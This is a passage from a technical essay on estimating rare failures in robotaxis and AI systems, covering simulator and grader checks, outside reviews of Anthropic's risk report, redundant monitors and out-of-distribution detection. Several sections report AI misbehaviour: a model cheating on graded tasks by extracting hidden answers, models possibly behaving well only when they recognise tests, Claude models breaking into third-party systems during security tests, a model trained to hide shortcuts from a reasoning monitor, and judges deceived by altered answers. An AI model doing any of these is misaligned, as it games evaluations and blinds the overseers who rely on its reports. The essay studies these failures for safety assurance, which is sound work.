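Engineers first choose a measure of danger, such as the time to collision. They then set a threshold, for example 2 seconds, and record by how much each near miss falls below it. For a sufficiently strict threshold, the theory says that under fairly general conditions these amounts approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

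P(below the threshold by more than y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Engineers estimate the scale σ and the shape ξ from the recorded near misses. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−y/σ). A collision is a near miss that reaches zero seconds, so they set y to 2 and multiply the result by the number of near misses.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet has 1,000 near misses below 2 seconds in a million miles, and 100 of these fall below 1.5 seconds. Three different shapes fit both counts exactly:

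| Shape ξ | Near misses below 1 second | Predicted collisions per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 21 | 2.4 |

The first shape allows no near miss closer than 0.65 seconds, so it rules out collisions. The second and third give estimates that differ by a factor of 24, and the only evidence for choosing between them is whether the fleet had about 10 or about 21 very close calls. Jones and colleagues' forecasts for language models were off by a factor of about 50 on average, and the error for traffic could be larger or smaller.

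Waymo's record allows a cruder test of the same idea, using minor harm to predict serious harm. Human drivers have about 58 serious crashes for every 1,024 injury crashes. At that ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would imply about ten serious ones. Waymo had three, and the probability of three or fewer at the human ratio is less than 1%.

The forecast fails because the two groups of crashes have different causes. Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of the human ones, and they probably cause fewer serious injuries than collisions at intersections. Here the extrapolation overestimated the danger, but it can also miss it. Most near misses on the road happen because a driver or a car detects a hazard late and brakes hard. If the software does not recognise the hazard at all, it does not brake, and the collision may be the first sign of trouble.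 Records of late but successful stops behind ordinary cars, however many, would not have revealed the error that caused two robotaxis to hit the towed pickup.

### Averages and clusters

Waymo and IIHS both conclude that the robotaxis are safer than human drivers where they now operate, though IIHS adds that they operate on a limited scale. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* supports this conclusion. It reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. Waymo argues convincingly that it has enough data to compare injury crashes, even though its mileage is tiny beside the trillions of miles Americans drive each year. The precision of the comparison depends on how many crashes its own cars and the benchmark drivers would have, and both numbers are now large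 enough for injuries.

A better objection is that an average can look good while the cars fail repeatedly in particular unusual situations. Suppose one mile in a thousand passes through awkwardly arranged roadworks, where human drivers crash at their usual rate. Over 271 million miles, they would have about one injury crash there. Robotaxis that were five times worse would have about five, adding only four to Waymo's total, too few to distinguish from chance.

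Some failures do not appear in crash rates. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether a software update had prevented Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said it had fully installed the update. Waymo had reported no collisions, so the incidents did not change its injury figures. Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, where problems with closed lanes led to a recall and restrictions in November, and covers cities with almost no snow.

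Robotaxis also make the same mistakes as one another in a way that human drivers do not. Two robotaxis hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other, and during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped on roads where the traffic signals had failed. A per-mile rate counts fifty cars that stop on fifty different days the same as fifty that block one district on the same night, although the second case would obstruct an ambulance much more.

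The two sides are partly answering different questions. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have been in fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, and a few hidden clusters would not overturn it. But that evidence reflects the mix of conditions the cars have met so far, and the injury-crash rate may change when a company expands elsewhere, as it did for the invented car in the icier city.

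Counting failures per encounter would help compare robotaxis with human drivers. For school buses, the rate would be the number of illegal passes divided by the number of stopped buses encountered, calculated for robotaxis and for human drivers on the same routes. Companies could calculate the robotaxi rate from their own recordings. The human rate is harder to calculate because public data rarely show how often people meet a given situation. Even Waymo cannot fully adjust its benchmark for conditions because it lacks detailed records of human mileage.

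Researchers would also need separate figures for each software version to see whether a fix worked. They would need a log of repeated situations to estimate how many kinds of failure the fleet has not yet encountered. California's new reports should help identify clusters of stuck cars, since companies must state whether several of their cars were stuck at once and whether they blocked an emergency vehicle. IIHS considers the current national system too weak to monitor a large expansion. Companies do not have to disclose their mileage to NHTSA, and Teoh and colleagues say that classifying crash reports by hand will become unsustainable as fleets grow.

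## Checking the simulator, the scenario set and the grader

A failure probability estimated in simulation depends on the simulator, the scenarios engineers run in it, and the grader, which is the program or person that decides which runs failed. Each of these can be wrong, so each needs its own evidence. An engineer who checks a simulator against a test track then has to trust the track's instruments, then whoever calibrated them, and so on with no obvious end.

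### Where the checking can stop

In practice the chain can be short, because an error in a tool matters only if it is big enough to change a decision. Suppose engineers are 99% sure that a car is safe enough if their simulator is accurate, and 90% sure that it is accurate. If they know nothing about what happens when it is inaccurate, they can be only about 89% sure that the car is safe enough. More simulated runs could raise that to 90% at most, and any further gain would have to come from checking the simulator.

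It also helps if each check uses something simpler than the thing it checks. For example, engineers can measure a stopping distance with a tape measure, which they can trust without a second study.

Some assumptions have no such check. Dietrich and colleagues derived a statistical limit for failure rates. DNV, an assurance company that took part in the work, accepts in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* that the limit holds only if the simulator resembles the real system and the assumed operating conditions are right. It argues that such evidence is still valuable when the assumptions are explicit, because other people can then examine and challenge them. That is reasonable, provided that somebody outside the company has enough information to challenge them.

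### The simulator

He and colleagues distinguish the dynamics of the system, φ, from the dynamics of its surroundings, π. A simulator has to imitate both, using estimates φ̂ and π̂, and either estimate can be wrong.

Engineers check much of φ̂ on a test track. They drive a manoeuvre, record the car's position and speed, repeat the manoeuvre in the simulator and compare the two recordings. For π̂ they need data from public roads, such as how closely drivers follow one another and how often they cut in.

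The European Union's approval rules for automated vehicles, and the matching United Nations guidelines, require a manufacturer that relies on simulation to show that its simulator is credible. The assessment covers what the simulator can do, how closely it reproduces measured data, whether its code and data are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the test. The manufacturer chooses which quantities to compare, sets a threshold for the match and runs physical tests. It must also estimate how uncertainty in the inputs and the model affects the results, and add a safety margin. The rules set no common threshold, and a manufacturer cannot calculate a margin for an effect it has not identified.

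Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) measured the gap between simulation and reality directly in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They simulated a self-driving car meeting a pedestrian, then repeated some of the cases on a test track in California with the real car and a dummy. Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track. Of those that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track. The simulator was therefore useful for choosing which cases to test on the track. But the other 6.7% of the cases that were safe in simulation were unsafe on the track, and that error rate is far larger than a failure probability of one in a million. They ran only a small number of tests and chose difficult cases, so the percentages do not apply to ordinary driving.

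Even close agreement in ordinary driving would not show that a simulator is accurate in the rare conditions that matter most. Suppose a simulator is exactly right about the invented car on dry and wet roads but gives it too much grip on ice, so that it fails there once in 10,000 trips instead of once in 1,000. The simulated failure probability is then 0.29 in a million, about a quarter of the true 1.19. If engineers compare 300 real trips in the natural mix of weather with the same trips in the simulator, there is a 74% chance that none of the trips involve ice. If they run all 300 on ice, the real car still has a 74% chance of finishing without a failure, and the simulated car will almost certainly do so too. Either comparison would therefore probably miss the simulator's tenfold error on ice.

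The engineers would do better to compare something they can measure on every trip. If the simulator assumes a friction coefficient of 0.15 on ice and the real value is 0.1, a car braking from 36 kilometres per hour stops in 34 metres in the simulator and in 51 metres on the track. A handful of braking tests would reveal the mistake. This works for errors whose cause somebody already suspects, such as a wrong value for grip. It can't check whether the simulator is right about how drivers behave around a pickup that a tow truck is pulling backwards, because nobody has a recording to compare with.

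Importance sampling makes this problem more pressing, because engineers usually have the least real data about the dangerous conditions it concentrates on.

### The scenario set

Even a perfect simulator shows only what happens in the scenarios people run. Engineers describe how thorough a scenario set is by its coverage, the share of some list of conditions or combinations that the tests include.

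The result depends on which conditions are listed. Nobody can test every combination of forty conditions that can each be present or absent, so combinatorial testing covers every pair of conditions instead. Nine well-chosen tests are enough to include all four versions of every pair, and the manufacturer could then report 100% coverage. But any five of those conditions have 32 combinations, and nine tests can include at most nine of them, so the tests may well miss a failure that needs one particular combination of five conditions. Leaving a condition off the list does not lower the score either.

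In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) examine coverage as part of a broad critique of how researchers test driving software. They treat road layout and traffic movements as separate things to cover. Many methods pick routes at random on a map, which rarely reaches unusual layouts. The ten built-in maps of CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, contain only two roundabouts in total, so software could drive an enormous number of random routes and hardly ever meet one.

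Li and colleagues also found that many test methods produce unavoidable crashes, which reveal little about the car. A manual review they cite found other vehicles at fault in 151 of 192 accidents generated by one testing program. In another experiment, with vehicles placed at random and moving at constant speed, the other vehicles were at fault in all 1,109 accidents. The researchers call this false rejection. It wastes engineers' time and makes the failure count meaningless.

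The opposite error, false acceptance, is more dangerous. In their example, a car approaches a green light at a speed that lets it drive through without changing anything. It passes the test, but so would a car that ignores traffic lights. A useful test has to force the car to do something observable.

Engineers cannot run every scenario, so they also need to infer results for the ones between their tests. Li and colleagues identify two assumptions that make this possible. The first, rationality, is that a car that passes a hard test will also pass easier versions. This assumption fails if, for example, a car waits when the gap in traffic is 20 metres but pulls out and misjudges the manoeuvre when the gap is 30. Under the second, determinacy, a car that completes an overtaking manoeuvre should also complete it when the test starts halfway through. Li and colleagues tested eight openly available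 driving programs, and most did not have both properties. Commercial software may be more consistent, but a manufacturer would have to show that before treating one passed test as evidence about similar scenarios.

To avoid unfair crashes, they restrict testing to situations the car can handle within its nominal conditions, then concentrate on the hardest of these. But those conditions assume that other road users obey the traffic rules and that the road has no temporary construction sites, so even full coverage would leave out some of the situations that have caused trouble for Waymo. The restriction suits a study of whether software drives competently, but it is a poor basis for claims about rare events. Applying the Good–Turing estimate to a log of surprises from public roads gives some indication of how much the scenario list still omits.

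### The grader

A simulator can detect a collision between cars with simple geometry, but there is no equally simple test for whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, so developers often use another language model as the judge. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested several such judges in *Know Thy Judge*. When they changed only the style of the answers, the share of harmful answers that a judge missed rose by up to 24 percentage points. When they altered the answers to deceive the judges, some judges classified every harmful answer as safe. Newer judges may well be better, but even a very good judge's errors can make the measurement of a rare failure useless.

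Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 answers, and the judge misgrades 1% of failures and 1% of good answers. A million answers contain 100 failures, and the judge flags 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 good answers. The measured failure rate is about 1%, roughly 100 times the true rate, and fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct.

A model that never failed would get about 10,000 flags instead of 10,098. Chance alone changes the number of flags by about 100 from one batch of a million to the next, so the developer could not tell the two models apart.

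There is a standard correction. If a is the share of good answers that the judge wrongly flags and b is the share of failures that it misses, then

P(fail) = (share flagged − a) / (1 − a − b)

With exact values of a and b, this gives the right answer on average. But if the developer believes a is 1% when it is really 0.9%, the formula gives a failure rate of about minus 9 in 10,000. To measure a with a standard error of one in 10,000, which is as large as the true failure rate, people would have to check about 990,000 good answers by hand.

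It takes less work to have people read only the flagged answers. They would read about 10,100 of the million and find the 99 real failures, so false alarms would no longer distort the estimate, but it would still omit the failures that the judge missed. If the judge missed half of all failures because they were written in an unfamiliar style, the developer would report half the true rate. To check for missed failures, people also have to read unflagged answers. If they read 30,000 and found no failures, the rule of three would put the failure rate among unflagged answers at no more than about one in 10,000, so the judge could still have missed as many failures as it found.

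The grader's error rate may also depend on the model under test. METR (2026), a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks before its release. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. A grader that checked only the final answer would have recorded a success. METR found that its measurement of the model's ability depended heavily on how it detected and counted cheating. A 1% error rate measured on honest attempts would not apply to a model that looks for weaknesses in the grader.

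### METR's review of Anthropic

A company that has built its own tests and graders can ask outsiders to check the whole argument. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, assesses the danger of misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. It argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

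Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Because this conclusion rests on limited capabilities, it needs to be reassessed whenever a more capable model arrives.

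They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. To see how much that matters, suppose an assessment always finds low risk when the risk is low, but also does so 90% of the time when the risk is high. A reader who started with even odds would be only 53% sure that the risk was low after the assessment found low risk.

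Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had engaged these reviewers on narrower terms than the closer access it later announced for outside evaluators. It could also veto the review or remove parts of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during that process.

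So METR could check the reasoning, but it had no separate measurements to check the facts against. It had been in a stronger position in May, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no", and that the survey was too small and crude to settle much. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

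When evaluators get closer access, outsiders may be unable to check their conclusions. Anthropic shared extensive private data with METR for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out of the same work, METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders have to trust METR's judgment, which also needs to be checked.

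Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR.

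A reviewer with no such ties could still repeat the company's mistakes. Anyone who works only from Anthropic's report will miss whatever its monitoring missed, much as separately written programs can fail on the same inputs. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, an outside evaluator who runs similar tests will be falsely reassured too. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, but Claude is Anthropic's own model and so is far from an independent reviewer.

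Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that auditors have much to audit against yet, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Training may also have only taught models to do well on the companies' alignment benchmarks. If so, different auditors would not help much until companies publish enough evidence for many researchers to argue about the methods.

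Outside review can still expose mistakes that the company can recognise once it looks. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real third-party systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January, and that staff noticed the omission only while assembling material for METR. A better grader would not have caught this mistake, because those transcripts were left out of the search.

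Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access and passed on 9.2 million transcripts, which Anthropic used Claude to review. The scan found the same four incidents again and no others of similar severity. The wider search makes another oversight of that kind less likely, but finding four known cases is weak evidence that the scan is reliable, since a scan that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

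## Checking the runtime monitor and its backup

A runtime monitor or a backup matters only when the main controller has gone wrong, so engineers need to know how it performs on those occasions. They can multiply the controller's overall failure rate by the safeguard's only if the two fail independently. If each fails once in 10,000 demands, independence would mean that both fail together once in 100 million. By the rule of three, engineers could support each separate figure with 30,000 failure-free demands, while testing the pair directly would take 300 million.

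The correct formula is

P(A and B fail) = P(A fails) · P(B fails | A fails)

The last term is the chance that safeguard B fails on a demand where A has failed. It equals B's ordinary failure probability only if the failures are independent. If B fails on a tenth of the demands where A fails, the pair fails once in 100,000 demands, a thousand times more often than multiplying their ordinary failure probabilities would predict. When glare blinds a camera that both a controller and its monitor use, both fail, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

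### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs fail independently when different people write them. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 test cases to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a program that had been through several million tests.

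Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 7 in 10,000. If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. This actually happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were in geometry. If three points lie on a straight line, the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed on every input that made the second fail.

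Combining programs still helped. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives an average failure rate of 4 in 100,000 for groups of three voting programs, about 18 times lower than for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about one in a million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated it by a factor of nearly 40.

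Knight and Leveson wrote the reply because Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of multi-version software, and three of his former students had blamed the result on casual programming and weak testing. The critics argued that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They also pointed out that the critics' main study had counted identical faults but had not tested for independence. Two programs can fail on the same input because of faults that look unrelated, so counting identical faults doesn't show whether programs fail independently.

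A NASA team that included one of the critics, John Kelly, tested 20 more programs on 921,000 inputs. The team used a development method close to the one the critics recommended, and the programs' failures were again not independent. Knight and Kelly both co-wrote the published study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991).

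Knight and Leveson claimed their result only for the problem they had studied, and their longest program had about 1,000 lines. Large systems may do better or worse. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, note that Airbus aircraft have flown a great deal with diverse flight-control software, apparently without a critical failure in the parts that use it. That record shows that the method can work, but not how much of the reliability comes from diversity.

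Language models have now made extra versions easy to produce, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with them again. If one model writes all the versions, they may well share more mistakes than the versions written by 27 students did.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain why programs fail together even when their authors never communicate. Take all the programs that people might write for some task, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. The average of θ(x) over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, is p, the failure probability of a randomly chosen program. For two programs chosen separately,

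P(both fail) = E[θ(x)²] = p² + Var(θ)

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in any other case joint failures are more common than p².

Suppose one demand in 1,000 is hard and causes 10% of programs to fail, while the rest cause no failures. Each program then fails once in 10,000 demands on average. Two programs written by separate teams both fail on an average of 1% of the hard demands, or once in 100,000 demands overall. This is a thousand times the rate for independent failures, even though neither team copied from the other.

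This effect comes from the task, so keeping the teams apart can't remove it, but having them use different methods can reduce it. Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the model to programs built by different methods. The extra term then becomes the covariance between how hard each input is for one method and how hard it is for the other. It can be negative if each method does well where the other does badly. A monitor that uses radar to check a camera-based controller is more likely to achieve this than one that analyses the same images with another neural network.

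### A backup that may be perfect

Engineers can rarely measure that covariance. Littlewood and Rushby avoid having to by arguing instead that the second safeguard may contain no design faults at all. Their approach grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor with two protection systems, either of which can shut it down. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software and was required to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is much simpler and does not depend on software, so engineers could argue that it might be free of design faults.

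Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it runs. (They leave worn-out hardware aside.) If p_A is the probability that channel A fails on a demand, and p_B is the probability that channel B is imperfect, then

P(both fail) ≤ p_A · p_B

This product is valid, but multiplying the failure probabilities of A and B would not be, because a demand that makes A fail is probably a hard one, so B is more likely to fail on it too. A's failure doesn't change the probability that B contains a fault, since B either contains one or doesn't, whatever demand arrives. The formula also assumes, pessimistically, that if B has any fault, it will fail whenever A does. The true failure probability may therefore be much lower than the product.

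The argument treats p_A and p_B as known numbers. In practice an assessor has to estimate them, and the same doubt can affect both. If A fails in testing because its developers misunderstood what the reactor needs, the assessor should also have less confidence in B. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability C for faults common to both channels and assume that the system always fails if such a fault exists:

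P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) · P_A · P_B

Here P_A and P_B are the assessor's estimates assuming there is no common fault. In the paper's example, A fails once in 1,000 demands, B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, and C is 1 in 100,000. The product of P_A and P_B is also 1 in 100,000, so adding C gives a total of about 2 in 100,000.

Making each channel more reliable would not help much. If P_A and P_B were both one in 10,000, their product would be one in 100 million, but C would keep the total just above one in 100,000. British nuclear guidance recommends that assessors claim no figure below one in 100,000 for common-cause failures.

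In *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, Littlewood and Povyakalo looked for a way to handle the assessor's uncertainty without assuming that the two estimates are independent. One rule from their work is to multiply the claims and add the doubts. An assessor who is 95% sure that p_A is below one in 10,000, and 90% sure that p_B is too, can be at least 85% sure that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands. The rule puts no limit on the failure probability within the remaining 15% of doubt, so it can't give an overall probability of failure.

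### Evidence for perfection

A clean test record is weak evidence that a channel is perfect. Suppose an assessor gives channel B a 10% chance of being imperfect, and expects an imperfect version to fail about once in 1,000 demands. After 3,000 failure-free demands, the chance of imperfection falls to about 0.6%. But if the assessor expects an imperfect version to fail only once in a million demands, the same test leaves that chance at almost exactly 10%. A single failure in the final tests would disprove the claim of perfection, and Littlewood and Rushby say engineers should then replace the whole channel.

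Most of the support has to come from the channel's simplicity, which should let people examine all of it, and from a computer-checked proof that the code meets a formal specification. Littlewood and Rushby think such evidence could justify a probability of imperfection between one in 100 and one in 10,000. They admit that nobody had experience of assessing this number, which is a serious gap because the result is proportional to it. Counting how many formally verified components later turned out to have critical faults would provide a better basis than an assessor's judgment.

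The same reasoning applies to a monitor that watches a controller continuously. The rate of undetected failures is at most the controller's failure rate times the probability that the monitor is imperfect, plus the failure rate of anything they share, such as sensors. If a controller breaks a safety rule once every 10,000 hours and its monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, undetected failures occur at most once every 10 million hours, not counting failures in shared parts.

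### What a proof of the monitor covers

To prove a monitor correct, engineers first state a property in a formal language, such as that the monitor must raise an alarm within a tenth of a second whenever the gap ahead is shorter than the stopping distance. They then prove that the code has this property, or use a tool that generates a provably correct monitor from it. The proof covers every sequence of readings that satisfies its assumptions, including sequences nobody has tested.

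A proof that a system is safe in every scenario doesn't need a distribution of conditions, unlike a failure probability from simulation. He and colleagues consider such a proof impractical for a whole self-driving car, because the computation becomes enormous and the results too cautious to be useful. They recommend proving that the failure probability is below a chosen threshold, but that proof depends on the assumed distribution, which leaves out unprecedented events. A small monitor can have the stronger guarantee because the property it checks is much simpler than driving.

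The guarantee is useful only if the monitor checks the right property. In May 1997 the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were struggling to recover from a series of stalls when their instrument displays went blank. A monitor had received real roll rates above 40 degrees per second. Its designers had considered such rates implausible and programmed it to treat them as a sign of a faulty data connection, so it triggered a reset. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor had not failed, since it did what its specification required. Proving that its code met that specification would have been possible but would not have kept the displays on.

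A proof also doesn't cover what happens to the alarm after it is raised. On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines because the tanks supplying them were empty, though other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that moved fuel between tanks could not send its commands to the pumps. A separate device measured the fuel levels and could warn of low fuel, but another computer ignored its warning unless both of the aircraft's fuel-control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers added this condition to avoid false alarms, but the condition made the warning depend on the computers it was supposed to check. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

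Littlewood and Rushby would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks. Such a monitor could have raised an alarm much earlier in the flight and would probably raise few false ones. More generally, they advise taking the monitored property from the argument that the whole aircraft is safe, because the detailed requirements for one component often contain the mistake. The sensors, computer hardware and proof tools also need their own evidence.

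### The limits of detecting unfamiliar inputs

Engineers can formally specify when a gap is too short, but not when a situation is unlike anything in the training data. So they usually train a detector on familiar examples and hope it flags unfamiliar ones.

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues studied when a detector can learn from familiar examples to recognize unfamiliar inputs. They call detection learnable if some training method comes arbitrarily close to the lowest error rate possible for that type of detector as it receives more familiar examples. The same method must do so for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs under consideration.

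Fang and colleagues prove that no method achieves this if the two kinds of input can overlap. For example, a picture of a wet street might come from an ordinary rainy day or from the start of a flood. The best rule for such pictures depends on how common floods are and what they look like, and the training data don't include that information.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs can be impossible even when they don't overlap with familiar ones. For example, a detector might be trained on pictures of dry and soaked roads. Damp roads could be a familiar condition that the sample missed, or an unfamiliar one that the detector should flag. The training data fit both possibilities, so any rule is wrong in one of them. More data would settle this case, because damp roads would eventually turn up if they were familiar. But with infinitely many possible inputs, any finite sample leaves other gaps. Fang and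 colleagues prove this impossibility for detectors of limited complexity that can accept infinitely many inputs as familiar.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, extended this negative result to detectors of any complexity. They also showed that detection becomes learnable under some additional assumptions, such as that every unfamiliar input lies more than a known distance from every familiar one. The detector can then accept any input within that distance of a training example and flag the rest. It will never miss an unfamiliar input, but it will raise false alarms until the training examples cover the familiar conditions. That could take a very large number of examples, because an input with ten measurements, each divided into ten ranges, has ten billion possible combinations.

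These theorems concern worst cases, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real data are more orderly. Fang, Li and colleagues likewise find in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) that detection is learnable for images whose content and style clearly differ from the familiar ones. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. So engineers have to specify what kind of unfamiliarity they expect, which is hardest for the unprecedented events they most want to detect. Koopman's two people with stop signs would be particularly difficult, because the scenes look alike but require different responses from the car.

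### Tests on less convenient data

Researchers usually score a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen unfamiliar input as stranger than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs. A common type of detector, which measures how far an image's features (the numbers the network computes from it) are from those of the training images, had an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so most dogs had features close to those of cats. Another common type of detector flags images about which the classifier is uncertain, so it can miss dogs that the classifier labels as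 cats with high confidence.

They also tested larger networks trained on many more kinds of image. To estimate the best possible result, they trained a classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which designers of a real detector could not do for unforeseen events. Even this classifier could not fully separate the harder sets. Focusing on the most useful features raised the distance-based detector's AUROC by more than 0.1 on average, but the useful features differed for each kind of unfamiliar image.

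Rankings of detectors also change from one field to another. In *SABRE* (2026), the detectors that did best on ordinary photographs did worse than chance on medical images of tissue, rating familiar tissue as stranger than unfamiliar images. Detectors that estimate how densely the familiar examples cluster did better. A system that reweighted the detectors by estimated reliability improved from 51.8 to 76.3 out of 100 on one set of tissue images. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found that the best detector for the same images can change when the underlying model changes. A company that updates its vision model therefore can't assume that the old detector is still the right choice.

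### What false alarms do to a good detector

Even an excellent detector can raise mostly false alarms when unfamiliar situations are rare. Suppose one situation in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector flags 99% of unfamiliar situations and 1% of familiar ones. Then only about one alarm in a hundred is real, as with the judge that graded a language model's answers.

People can recheck a judge's grades later, but a car has to respond to each alarm immediately. If remote staff see 99 false alarms for every real one, they may stop looking carefully. If the car stops at every alarm, it will block traffic in about one of every hundred situations.

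For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000. Engineers can lower it by raising the alarm threshold, but then the detector misses more unfamiliar situations. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar situations follow bell curves of equal width, raising the threshold that far reduces detection from 99% to 82%. The detector in this example, with an AUROC of about 0.9995, is also far better than those in the experiments above. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a detector with an AUROC of 0.9 would catch only 30% of unfamiliar situations at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

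Another option is to raise an alarm only when two detectors agree. If each has a false-alarm rate of 1% and their errors are independent, both raise a false alarm only once in 10,000 situations. Together they still catch 98% of unfamiliar situations, and about half of the joint alarms are real. But a familiar scene that triggers one detector, such as a street in low winter sun, may well trigger the other. If the second detector repeats 30% of the first one's false alarms, only about 3% of joint alarms are real.

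A monitor can also look for unfamiliar situations by checking predictions against what happens next. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) describes one that compares each vehicle's predicted path with the path it then takes, and raises an alarm when the pattern of errors changes. In principle, this could have exposed the mistake about the towed pickup in Phoenix even if the software was confident in its prediction, because the pickup kept departing from its predicted path. But the monitor needs time to distinguish a real change from ordinary errors, and settings that produce fewer false alarms also delay detection.

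Fleet size makes the choice harder. If 3,000 Waymo cars were driving at once, each raising one false alarm per hour, and every alarm went to the 70 remote staff on duty, each person would receive one about every 84 seconds. The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what the car does in response. Slowing down briefly does little harm, but stopping in a traffic lane can cause a crash.

### Training that spoils the monitor

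Training can make a language model harder to monitor. Some monitors read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning.

The shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that counted admissions would have recorded a large improvement whether or not the model was taking fewer shortcuts. The penalty seems to have trained the model to omit the evidence that such a monitor would need. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

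## Fallback and escalation designs in engineering practice

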